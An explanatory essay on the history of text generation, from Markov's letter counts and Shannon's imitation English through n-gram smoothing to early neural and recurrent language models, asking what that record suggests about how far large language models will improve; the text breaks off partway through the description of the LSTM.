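# What the history of early text generators says about how far large language models will go

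## How early text generators and today's models work, and what is being asked

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. This definition covers both the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and simple tables of word counts that can be filled in by hand. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted letters in a poem in 1913, and the American engineer Claude Shannon generated imitation English from letter and word statistics in 1948. Engineers later built speech recognisers and translation programs around word counts, until neural networks replaced this approach during the 2010s. The transformer has been the leading neural design since 2017.

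Large language models have improved very quickly, and people now use this history to argue about how much further they will go. Some take it as a warning because earlier methods improved for a while and then stalled, while others are encouraged that a stronger method replaced each one that stalled. Judging either reading takes some knowledge of how the systems work and what researchers measured in them.

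### One task

All of these systems perform next-token prediction. A token is a character, a word, or a piece of a word. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, including "ech", "id" and "na". Given some text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A decent model gives "blue" or "clear" a fair share of the probability and "refrigerator" almost none.

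Stanford's statistics lecture *Generative models for text* describes a simple loop that turns such predictions into text. The program predicts the next word from the text so far, appends it, and repeats with the longer text. It usually picks each word at random, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so one opening can lead to many continuations. Shannon's imitation English and a chatbot's answer both come from this loop. Early and current models differ in how they calculate the probabilities and how much of the preceding text they can use.

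### A Markov chain by hand

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. In the simplest Markov text generator, the present state is the last word, and training means counting which word follows which. For example, the training text might be three sentences: "the dog saw the cat", "the cat saw the bird" and "the bird sang". With a marker at the start and end of each sentence, the counts are as follows.

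| Current word | the | dog | cat | bird | saw | sang | end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| saw | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| sang | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. After "the", "dog" has probability 1/5, and "cat" and "bird" have 2/5 each. *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes workshops in which about 400 people, many of them senior Australian public servants, built tables like this from children's books and generated sentences with dice.

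A ten-sided die can pick the words. The start row allows only "the". In the row for "the", 1 and 2 stand for "dog", 3 to 6 for "cat" and 7 to 10 for "bird". A roll of 2 gives "dog", after which the table allows only "saw" and then "the". A roll of 9 then gives "bird". After "bird", "sang" and the end of the sentence are equally likely, and a low roll picks "sang". The result is "the dog saw the bird sang".

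The probability of that sentence is 1/5 × 2/5 × 1/2, or 1/25. The grammatical sentence "the dog saw the bird", which is also absent from the training text, has the same probability. Once the chain reaches "bird", it is equally likely to stop or add "sang", whatever came earlier, so it makes no difference that the sentence already has a verb.

A longer memory fixes this. The order of a Markov text generator is the number of preceding tokens it uses, so the table above has order 1. In an order-3 table, each row starts from a sequence of three words. "Saw the bird" then leads only to the end of the sentence, and "sang" can follow "the bird" only at the beginning of a sentence. The generator can no longer produce the faulty sentence, but it can't produce any other new sentence either, only the three in its training text. Training on a larger text reduces this copying but doesn't eliminate it.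 Stanford's order-3 generator reproduced a full sentence of the Gettysburg Address, and Zompist's web page *Messing with Markov* reports the same copying from *The Wind in the Willows*.

Markov was responding to a rival, Pavel Nekrasov, who had argued that the law of large numbers holds only for independent events and had used that claim to argue for free will, according to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013). Markov proved that the law also covers many chains of dependent events. Link's *Traces of the Mouth* explains that Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* gave Markov his first real data for checking the theory. Markov took the first 20,000 letters, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and sorted them into vowels and consonants. Vowels made up 43 per cent. If neighbouring letters had been independent, the text would have contained about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels,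 but Markov found 1,104.

Shannon (1948) used the same mathematics to produce text in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. He mostly sampled from ordinary books instead of using tables of counts. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then opened it at another page, read on until that letter appeared, and wrote down the letter after it. Repeating this with each new letter produces text with letter pairs in the same proportions as English. Matching on two letters instead of one gave "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID". Matching on a single whole word gave "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

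Shannon noted that the samples became more like English at every step, and that they held together over about twice the range the procedure took into account. Shannon wrote that going further would be interesting, but that "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

### How much of the past each design can use

An n-gram model generalises the hand-built table. It estimates the probability of the next token from the n minus 1 tokens before it. To do this, it counts how often that token follows those n minus 1 tokens in the training text, then divides by how often those n minus 1 tokens occur. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates the limitation with the phrase "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram model sees only "city in", so it cannot use "London" to predict the next word. The same text puts the largest realistic n at 4 or 5, because longer sequences recur too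 rarely to give useful counts. Working systems also rely on smoothing, which gives some probability to sequences that never occurred in training.

A recurrent network has no fixed cut-off. It reads one token at a time and, after each, updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarizes everything so far. The network computes the next-token probabilities from that summary. "London" can therefore influence the prediction from any distance, at least in principle, as *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, also notes. But the summary has a fixed size. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, over the length of a novel, a recurrent network must compress or overwrite the early chapters to make room for later ones. The most widely used form, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds learned gates that control what the summary keeps.

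The transformer replaces the running summary with a separate vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its context window, which is the stretch of preceding text it can use. The vectors pass through a stack of processing blocks. In each block, attention mixes information from earlier positions into each later one, with weights that depend on the content of the vectors. After the last block, the network converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. The network can directly use any token in the window, however far back, but tokens outside the window have no effect. During training, it processes all positions in a passage at once, whereas a recurrent network must process them in order. According to *LLMs4All*, this parallelism allowed models to grow dramatically larger.

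A transformer with a fixed window meets the definition of a Markov chain if the whole window counts as the state. Scientific American's *A Random Walk through the English Language* similarly describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as learning "a gigantic Markov chain".

Neural models also obtain their probabilities differently. A count table stores "the cat saw" and "the kitten saw" as unrelated rows, so counts for one don't inform predictions for the other. A neural network starts with random parameters (its adjustable numbers), and training repeatedly changes them slightly to make the actual next tokens in the training text more probable. In the process, the network learns to represent similar words in similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes the contrast as one between generalising and storing counts, but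 notes that neural models' predictions correlate strongly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training.

Williamson reproduces samples from a small transformer at successive points in its training on Shakespeare. Given the prompt "to be or not", the model produces near-random letters after 200 training steps, recognisable words and a speaker's name after 1,000, and a passable imitation after 2,400. The samples progress much like Shannon's, although Shannon lengthened the memory at each stage and here only the amount of training changed.

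### Loss, bits and perplexity

Researchers compare language models by how much probability they gave to each token that came next in a text outside the training data. The surprise at a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1 has none. Loss is the average surprise per token, and lower is better.

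The hand-built chain, for example, makes six predictions on "the dog saw the bird" and the end marker that follows it. It gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1, 1/5, 1, 1, 2/5 and 1/2. The surprises are 0, 2.32, 0, 0, 1.32 and 1 bits, which total 4.64 bits, so the loss is about 0.77 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss, here about 1.7, which means that on average the chain is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens. The perplexity is low because the toy language has few words and most of its transitions allow only one next token.

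Newspaper text is harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 (about 9.9 bits per word) for a model that used only word frequencies, 170 (about 7.4 bits) for a 2-gram model and 109 (about 6.8 bits) for a 3-gram model. The first word of context removed 2.5 bits and the second only about 0.6. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, which complicates drawing a single curve from the 1980s to the present.

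Loss cannot fall to zero, because writers have real choices. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tried to measure how much unpredictability remains when a reader uses all the available context. Letter frequencies alone leave 4.14 bits of uncertainty per letter, letter pairs leave 3.56, and triples leave about 3.3. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer sequences, so he had a person guess each letter of an unfamiliar text until they got it right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. He used the pattern of guesses to calculate upper and lower bounds, and put the remaining uncertainty at roughly one bit per letter. Uncertainty that no model could remove is now called irreducible loss. Shannon's estimate comes from a handful of guessing experiments, and he expected even longer context to lower it.

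### Three meanings of "predict"

People who ask whether the history of text generators predicts the future of large language models may be asking any of three questions, and each requires different evidence.

One concerns loss: do past measurements allow anyone to forecast how well future models will predict text? This is the narrowest question and the easiest to test. Its modern instrument is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. Williamson gives the usual form:

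L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches L∞. Williamson calls these laws reliable predictors of loss but stresses that many mysteries remain about why they hold. Each law describes a single design, and whether the curves of older designs carry any information about newer ones is a separate question.

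Another question is what future models will be able to do, which loss does not settle. Jurafsky and Martin caution that a better perplexity does not guarantee a better speech recogniser or translator, although perplexity and performance usually improve together. Williamson calls the link between scaling and capabilities "subtle".

Part of the trouble is that loss averages over very different tokens. Williamson contrasts a whimsical sentence about a monkey called Genius, where a reader can only make reasonable guesses at the next word, with a proof in a graduate algebraic geometry textbook, where the missing token names a point. A reader who follows the geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Suppose one token in a thousand is of the textbook kind, and a new model cuts the surprise at those tokens from 4 bits to 0.1. The average loss then falls by about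 0.004 bits. That drop would be invisible on most charts, yet the new model would be completing proof steps that the old one could not.

The abilities of today's models also depend on post-training, which follows next-token prediction and includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Williamson credits it with turning a raw predictor into a system that can write working code and correct mathematics. Word-counting models had no comparable stage, so their history offers no direct evidence of its effects.

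The remaining question is whether the record shows a ceiling, a level that more data and compute (the arithmetic spent on training or running a model) would not raise. A ceiling can come from a model's design. For example, an order-2 chain never uses a word five places back, however much text goes into its table. A ceiling can also come from a shortage of data, computing power or money, or from the task itself, as irreducible loss does. Irreducible loss certainly exists, but it is a limit on prediction, and nobody has worked out what a model that reached it could or could not do.

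AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that a trend doesn't show when it is about to flatten, and gives two examples. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because the market came to value fuel efficiency over speed. Processor makers stopped raising clock speeds in the 2000s, when further increases cost too much and achieved too little.

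### Two inferences from one record

Some people who follow the field do not expect the record to settle how far language models will go. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) says he would not be surprised if models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if the next five years brought only ordinary improvement. Others draw one of two incompatible conclusions from the record.

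The pessimistic argument is that large language models will slow down as earlier methods of generating text did. Each of those methods improved quickly and then slowed for reasons built into its design. Counting methods ran out of repeated sequences to count, and recurrent networks had to compress an ever longer past into a summary of fixed size. More data and faster machines improved each method, but only a different design overcame its limits. The transformer has a bounded window, its basic training is next-token prediction, and on this view nothing marks it as an exception. Its good recent results don't count against the argument, because every earlier method also had good results shortly before it slowed.

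A 2024 commentary in Fortune placed large language models near the top of an S-curve, the path of slow start, rapid rise and plateau that it said every major technology follows. *An AI Plateau?*, published in EDUCAUSE Review in September 2025, was more cautious. It concluded from the history of technology that several more breakthroughs will be necessary, and that large language models "may be the current plateau along a longer ascent".

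The optimistic inference starts from the same events. Each stage had a well-understood obstacle, which the next design removed. The recurrent network removed the fixed cut-off, and the transformer removed the single summary. The task stayed the same throughout, so the gains accumulated. The task also sets no obvious limit on ability, because predicting the next token of a proof or a working program can require whatever understanding went into writing it. Williamson argues that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". On this view, the prediction that the current obstacle is the final one has been wrong at every stage so far.

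The essayist Gwern points to how far models advanced between a small character-level recurrent network in 2015 and Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Flamingo in early 2022, and suspects that many sceptics have not absorbed the size of those steps. Writing about GPT-3, Gwern had already argued that models could become much larger at an affordable cost, and that the design had known flaws still to fix. Williamson, drawing on present-day evidence, similarly calls continued improvement the most rational hypothesis without a theory of why the models work.

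Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one method. The pessimistic inference is based on the history of a single design, and the optimistic one on the whole series of designs that replaced one another. Both could be right if transformers level off and another design continues the progress. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers this possibility and asks how much a future "new paradigm" would share with present models. Two prominent sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, usually say the field went wrong with large language models. Yet LeCun thinks the first systems with human-level general intelligence may still come from deep learning, the broader family of many-layered neural networks that includes transformers. A forecast that "this approach" will stall therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies which methods it covers.

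## The record of word-counting models, 1948 to 2014

Shannon stopped at pairs of words because longer sequences were too laborious to produce by hand. Computers removed that obstacle, and in the 1970s engineers began to build n-gram models into speech recognisers. A recogniser often has to choose between sentences that sound alike, such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach". It multiplies the probability of the sound given each sentence by the sentence's own probability, which comes from the n-gram model, and picks the sentence with the highest product. Spelling correctors, handwriting readers and translation programs came to use n-gram models in much the same way.

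The largest training texts grew about 50,000-fold, from tens of millions of words in the early 1990s to two trillion in 2007, while the models' basic design hardly changed. The record therefore shows fairly clearly how more data affected one simple method.

### Why counts run out

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 3-gram model has 2.5 billion (50,000 × 50,000) possible two-word contexts, and a 5-gram model has about 6 × 10^18 possible four-word contexts. A training text of two trillion words could contain at most one in three million of those four-word contexts.

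Most of those contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever write, so this comparison exaggerates the difficulty. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, Rosenfeld's 2000 review of the field, gave a fairer measure. A program counted every three-word sequence in 38 million words of newspaper articles, yet a third of the sequences in new articles from the same source were not among them. Most of the sequences it had counted occurred only once. Specialists call this problem data sparsity.

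Sparse counts cause two opposite errors, which *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) illustrates with the words "party on". Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times in the training text and "Tuesday" never follows it. Dividing the counts gives "Tuesday" a probability of zero, so a speech recogniser can never output it there, however clearly the speaker pronounces it. If one of the 20 occurrences is "party on Stan Chen's birthday", the same division gives "Stan" a probability of 1/20, which is far too high.

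### Smoothing, step by step

Smoothing methods correct both errors by taking some probability from the sequences in the table and giving it to sequences missing from it. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good showed that the share to reserve for unseen events is roughly the number of events seen exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If 300 of the 1,000 three-word sequences in a text occur only once, about 30 per cent of the next sequences will be new.

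In 1987, Slava Katz built this result into a method called backoff, in which the model uses a shorter context when a sequence is missing from the table. Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney published an improved version in 1995. An invented example shows both methods. The word "on" occurs ten times in a training text, followed by "Monday" four times, "Friday" three times, "time" twice and "Stan" once. For simplicity, the only other candidates are "Tuesday" and "Francisco", which never follow "on".

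The model first subtracts a fixed discount, here 0.5, from every count above zero. "Monday" falls from 4/10 to 3.5/10, and the other three words lose the same amount. This frees 4 × 0.5/10, or 0.2, of the probability. (Katz used Good's formula to set the discounts. A fixed discount is simpler, and Kneser and Ney used one.)

The model then divides the 0.2 between the two unseen words. Katz's method divides it in proportion to how often each word occurs in the whole text. If "Francisco" occurs 50 times and "Tuesday" ten times, "Francisco" gets five-sixths of it. That is a bad guess, because "Francisco" almost always follows "San". Kneser and Ney's method instead divides it in proportion to how many different words come before each unseen word in the text. If "Francisco" follows only one word and "Tuesday" follows nine, "Tuesday" gets nine-tenths.

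| Next word | Count after "on" | Plain division | Backoff by frequency | Kneser-Ney backoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Friday | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| time | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Stan | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Francisco | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The most successful version, interpolated Kneser-Ney, shares the freed probability among all words, including those the model has seen in that context. For a context of one word v, the formula is:

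P(w | v) = (C(v w) − D) / C(v) + λ(v) × N(w) / N

C stands for a count in the training text, D is the discount, and λ(v) is the share of probability freed by discounting. N(w) is the number of different words that come before w, and N is the sum of N(w) over the vocabulary. If w never follows v, the first term is zero. The formula shares the freed probability among all words, including those that do follow v, because a count of one is unreliable and the second term corrects it with information from the rest of the text. A model with a longer context repeats the procedure, passing the freed probability from "party on" to "on" and from "on" to single words.

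Google's translation researchers later adopted a much cruder method, which they named Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is in the table, its score is the plain ratio of counts. If not, the program drops the earliest word of the context and multiplies the resulting score by 0.4. In the example above, if "Friday" never follows "party on", its score is 0.4 × 3/10, or 0.12. These scores don't add up to one, so they aren't true probabilities, but they are quick to compute and good enough for ranking candidates. *The COUNT* (2026) still uses the method to score continuations before training a neural model.

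Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, compared the three methods in 5-gram models of the same 0.8 billion words of English. Perplexity was 67.6 (6.08 bits per word) with Kneser-Ney, 79.9 (6.32 bits) with Katz and 87.9 (6.46 bits) with Stupid Backoff, after rescaling its scores to add up to one. The choice of smoothing made a difference of nearly 0.4 bits, more than most other refinements researchers tried in those years. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports that Stupid Backoff performs about as well as Kneser-Ney on much larger texts. This makes sense because smoothing compensates for missing counts, and a larger text has fewer of them.

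### One bit of progress

By 2001 researchers had proposed many other improvements, but they had usually tested each one alone. Goodman, then at Microsoft Research, rebuilt most of the promising techniques published since 1987 and tested them separately and together. He trained the models on samples of business news ranging from 100,000 to 284 million words. The baseline was a 3-gram model with Katz smoothing, the usual choice at the time.

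Besides Kneser-Ney smoothing and longer contexts, the combination used four techniques. Caching raises the probability of words that have already occurred in the same document. Clustering groups similar words, so that "party on Wednesday" in the training text makes "party on Tuesday" more likely. Skipping ignores one word of the context, so that "show Stan a good time" makes "show John a good time" more likely. Sentence mixtures train separate models for different kinds of sentence, such as market reports and company news, and weight them by how well each fits.

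Together these techniques cut perplexity by 50 per cent on the smallest text. Halving perplexity removes one bit of loss, the "bit" in Goodman's title. The reduction was 41 per cent, or about 0.8 bits, on the largest text, and 38 per cent, or about 0.7 bits, on a version without punctuation. A 30 per cent improvement over a good baseline was significant and rare, according to a rule of thumb in Rosenfeld's review. Yet the recogniser made only 8.9 per cent fewer word errors.

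The gain shrank on larger texts because some of the techniques were substitutes for data. Clustering gained about 0.2 bits on the smallest text and 0.1 on the largest. The gain from caching fell from as much as 0.6 bits to 0.23, and caching didn't reduce the recogniser's errors. With a cache, one mistake can lead to another. In Goodman's example, a system that has transcribed "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" may then transcribe "speech recognition" as "beach wreck ignition". The gain from sentence mixtures instead grew with more data, from about 0.1 bits to nearly 0.3.

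Goodman also measured how much each additional word of context helped, up to 20-grams. With Kneser-Ney smoothing and the largest text, going from 4-grams to 5-grams gained 0.06 bits, going to 6-grams gained another 0.02, and going to 7-grams another 0.01. Longer n-grams gained nothing more. With only 100,000 words of text, the improvement stopped at 3-grams. Nearly 3,000 times as much text therefore extended the useful context from two words to between four and six.

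One apparent limit of word-counting models was partly due to a flaw in the technique. Earlier experiments had found little benefit in contexts longer than two words, and Goodman got the same result with Katz smoothing, which performed best around 3-grams and worse with longer sequences. Most five-word sequences in a table have a count of one, and Katz's method handles such counts badly. With better smoothing, the same data supported longer contexts. A researcher who had only the Katz results could easily have concluded that words further back carry no useful information.

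These gains required much larger models. Goodman's full combination was very roughly 32 times the size of a standard 3-gram model, and he could run it only by storing just the values that his test sentences required. Commercial systems deleted rare sequences to save memory, which undid much of the benefit. When Chelba and colleagues cut their 5-gram table from 1.1 billion entries to 15 million, perplexity rose from 67.6 to 243 with Kneser-Ney smoothing and from 79.9 to 127.5 with Katz smoothing, so Kneser-Ney went from being the better method to being much the worse one.

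### Two trillion words

The next large gains came from translation. Translation programs of that period learned possible translations of words and phrases from texts available in both languages, then used a language model to choose the most fluent combination. Texts with translations are scarce, but any text in the target language can train the language model, so the language model could grow with the web.

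Researchers usually scored translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many of the word sequences in a program's output, usually one to four words long, also occur in a human translation of the same sentence, and it penalises output that is too short. BLEU is quick and inexpensive, but its scores don't always match human judgments, and it may have favoured phrase-based systems of this kind.

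*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google, as recalled by a co-author who attended. Och showed a bar chart of translation quality against the number of words used to train the language model. Quality rose with every bar, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. People in the audience feared that years of their research had become pointless.

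Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) described the method behind these results in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. They trained on up to two trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams, using a new smoothing method called Stupid Backoff to make this practical. According to Saphra and colleagues, translation quality rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the text raised the BLEU score by the same amount.

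A later experiment indicates how large the steps were. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, built n-gram models in several languages from a public archive of web pages. In one test, they added increasing amounts of web text to an English-to-Spanish translation system and scored it on news articles from two translation contests. The gains over the same system without the web text were:

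| Lines of web text added | BLEU gain, 2012 test | BLEU gain, 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 million | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 200 million | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 400 million | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 800 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The text doubled about 4.7 times from the first row to the last, and each doubling added on average roughly 0.3 BLEU on the 2012 test and 0.1 on the 2013 test. Even these figures may be too high, because the web pages may have included some of the test sentences.

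The English model was the largest. Its training text had 975 billion tokens after the removal of duplicate lines, which had made up about 80 per cent of the English data (the line "Add to" alone occurred 1.4 billion times). The finished model took up 5.6 terabytes. It held 264 billion different five-word sequences, so even in a text of nearly a trillion tokens, each sequence had occurred fewer than four times on average.

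On English news, this model had a perplexity of 58, against 93 for a combination of smaller and cleaner collections, a gain of about two-thirds of a bit per word. In French, however, the web model did slightly worse than the cleaner collections, with 65.5 against 60.8. When Buck and colleagues added their models to five strong translation systems, BLEU rose by 0.5 points for English to German, 1.4 for English to Hindi, and amounts in between for the others. Only the Hindi-to-English system used the huge English model, and its BLEU score rose from 15.3 to 16.2.

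### What specialists expected

Rosenfeld thought in 2000 that the improvement from more text was already levelling off. He agreed that data had improved language models "dramatically" wherever it became available, and he expected online text to keep growing exponentially, but he did not expect the models then in use to improve by a significant factor. He cited an informal estimate from IBM that 2-gram models stop improving after several hundred million words and 3-gram models after a few billion, and some fields already had that much text.

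By this estimate, each extra word of context needs about ten times as much text. If the ratio held, 5-gram models would level off at a few hundred billion words, about the scale that Google and Buck's group reached. This projection is rough, but it explains how Rosenfeld could be right about 3-grams while larger texts kept producing gains. With more text, engineers could move to longer contexts.

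Rosenfeld also doubted that text of the wrong kind would help much. For modeling casual telephone conversations, two million words of transcribed calls were far better than 140 million words of broadcast news. By some estimates, another million words of calls would have helped more than 30 million words from other sources. Even a model trained on one newswire had twice the perplexity on another newswire from the same period as it had on its own.

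Rosenfeld's remedy was to add knowledge about language. He pointed out that an n-gram model would work the same way on a sequence of arbitrary symbols, and he quoted Fred Jelinek, a leading advocate of statistical methods, who wanted to "put language back into language modeling". Rosenfeld proposed that people correct the machine's word groups by hand, for example by placing "Tuesday" with the other weekdays even if it was rare in the training text. He also wanted to encode linguists' beliefs as starting assumptions that enough data could override.

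Researchers in translation spent years on methods based on grammar and meaning, but Saphra and colleagues conclude that this work produced no lasting inventions. Another idea on Rosenfeld's list of promising directions was more successful. He wrote that an n-gram model treats "bank" as no closer to "loan" than to "Brazil", although the vocabulary surely has far fewer underlying dimensions than words. Neural language models learn these lower-dimensional representations from text, without a linguist's help.

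Goodman was gloomier, though partly in jest. He titled a closing section of his report "All hope abandon, ye who enter here", and a note in the margin describes it as a "long rambling cynical diatribe". In it he argued that there was no hope of practical reductions in speech recognition errors. Researchers knew how to beat the 3-gram model, he wrote, but no improvement was worth the extra memory and time. Training on more text would probably have achieved as much as the elaborate methods.

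He also thought that perplexity, the field's measure of success, exaggerated progress. Cutting perplexity from 100 to 90 sounds like a 10 per cent improvement, but the loss falls only from 6.64 to 6.49 bits, or about 2 per cent. He suspected that recognition errors follow the loss, but admitted that he had little evidence. Weak baselines also exaggerated progress, because papers typically compared a new method for using distant words with a plain 3-gram model, and almost never with a well-smoothed 5-gram model or one with a cache.

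Goodman still saw some hope in making models smaller, adapting them to new subjects, applying them to new problems, and basic research. In a passage marked "boring details" in the margin, he compared count models with an early neural network by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, training his models on the same data. His strongest count model had a perplexity of 254.6, and the network, combined with a 3-gram model, had reached 258. He called the neural approach "a very promising area of research".

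### What kind of plateau it was

One possible explanation is that n-gram models had nearly reached the limit of how well any model can predict text. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about one bit per letter. An English word with its space takes about five and a half characters, so the irreducible loss would be roughly 5.5 bits per word, or a perplexity of 45. Buck's English model had a loss of about 5.9 bits per word, which would leave only 0.4 bits to gain.

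But Shannon's estimate is too uncertain to support that conclusion. The lowest possible perplexity would be about 17 if the true value were 0.75 bits per letter and about 117 if it were 1.25 bits, and n-gram models had already done better than 117. The texts also differ, since modern tests count punctuation marks as words and some of those are easy to predict. In a later method, which Rosenfeld mentions, people bet on the next letter, and the size of their bets shows how likely they think each letter is. This method also measures only how well people predict, so a better predictor could always lower the figure.

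Direct comparisons between people and models are more informative. In the 1980s IBM's researchers asked people to predict or correct text and compared their performance with that of language models, and other groups later repeated such experiments. People improved on the models "easily, routinely and substantially", in Rosenfeld's words, apparently by drawing on grammar, common sense and knowledge of the subject. Text evidently contained regularities that n-gram models missed. Results on the benchmark of Chelba and colleagues confirm this without relying on people. The best n-gram model reached a perplexity of 67.6, while a recurrent network combined with n-gram features reached 51 on the same test after training on the same words.

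That result is also evidence against a simple shortage of data as the explanation, at least at this scale, since the better model had no more text to learn from. N-gram models were short of data largely because they treat every sequence as unrelated to every other, so the text they need multiplies with each word of context. Clustering and skipping eased this a little by letting similar sequences share their counts, but both still relied on a table of counts.

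The plateau therefore reflected diminishing returns from a particular method. It was also partly a matter of cost, because the loss was still falling and translations were still improving in 2014. Saphra and colleagues explain that Google's 2007 model used up the computing power that earlier researchers had neglected. After that, each step meant paying for twice as much hardware or waiting about two years for its price to halve. At 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU per doubling, a team with a fixed budget would have waited roughly 7 to 20 years to gain one point. Well-funded groups looked for faster gains elsewhere. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware and better software allowed a university group to win a leading translation contest in 2013.

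Och's chart gave no sign that its trend would lose importance. The trend never visibly flattened, but neural translation overtook it. Saphra and colleagues compare the chart with a 2020 chart for transformers, in which loss also improves steadily each time the data grows by a constant factor, and call the two strikingly similar. People continued to build word-counting models after neural translation took over, up to the trillion-token model of *Infini-gram* (2024).

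## The record of neural text generators, 2003 to 2020

Count models ran short of data because a table treats each sequence of words as unrelated to every other. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a neural network that can apply what it learns from one sentence to others with similar words. The network was slow and beat count models by a modest margin. On one standard test, though, its successors had cut perplexity from 141 to about 50 by 2019 without extra training text, and models trained on web text had reached 20.5 by 2020.

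### Sharing between similar words

Suppose the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". Bengio and colleagues wanted this sentence to make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, because the corresponding words play similar roles. The two sentences share only the word "in", so a count table can't connect them.

Their network gives every word in the vocabulary its own vector of 30 to 100 numbers. To predict the next word, it looks up the vectors of the preceding words and joins them into one long list, x. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

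y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

W, U and H are tables of adjustable weights, b and d are lists of adjustable constants, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The network turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Training adjusts the word vectors along with the weights. "Cat" and "dog" occur among similar words, so they end up with similar vectors, which lead to similar predictions. Training on a sentence about a cat therefore also raises the probability of the same sentence about a dog. The same happens when several words are replaced at once, so one training sentence makes a very large number of others more probable.

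The network can also use longer contexts without growing much. Each extra word of context multiplies the possible rows of a count table by the size of the vocabulary, but the network needs only enough new weights for one more vector. The network was slow, however, because it had to score the whole vocabulary to get the probability of a single word. Five training passes through 14 million words of Associated Press news took about three weeks on 40 processors.

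The team first trained on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied English texts. The best count model had a perplexity of 312, and the network, averaged with a 3-gram model, had 252, a gain of 0.31 bits per word. On the much larger Associated Press text, the perplexities were 117 and 109, a gain of only 0.10 bits per word.

### Carrying information past the window

Bengio's network still had a fixed window of a few words. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, uses the word "hello" to explain how a recurrent network avoids one. After the first "l" the next letter is "l", and after the second it is "o". A network that received only the current letter would have to make the same prediction both times. A recurrent network combines the current letter with its hidden state, the running summary of everything before it:

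h(t) = tanh(A h(t−1) + B x(t))

Here x(t) is the current token, h(t−1) is the old state, h(t) is the new one, and A and B are tables of weights. The two "l"s are identical inputs, but they are combined with different old states, so the new states differ and the predictions can differ. The network applies the same weights at every step, even if the exact sequence has never occurred before.

In practice simple recurrent networks have trouble learning long-range connections. Training has to trace each error back through all the intervening steps, and the correction is multiplied at every step, so it tends to shrink to nothing or explode. The LSTM adds a memory cell that changes mainly by addition:

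c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

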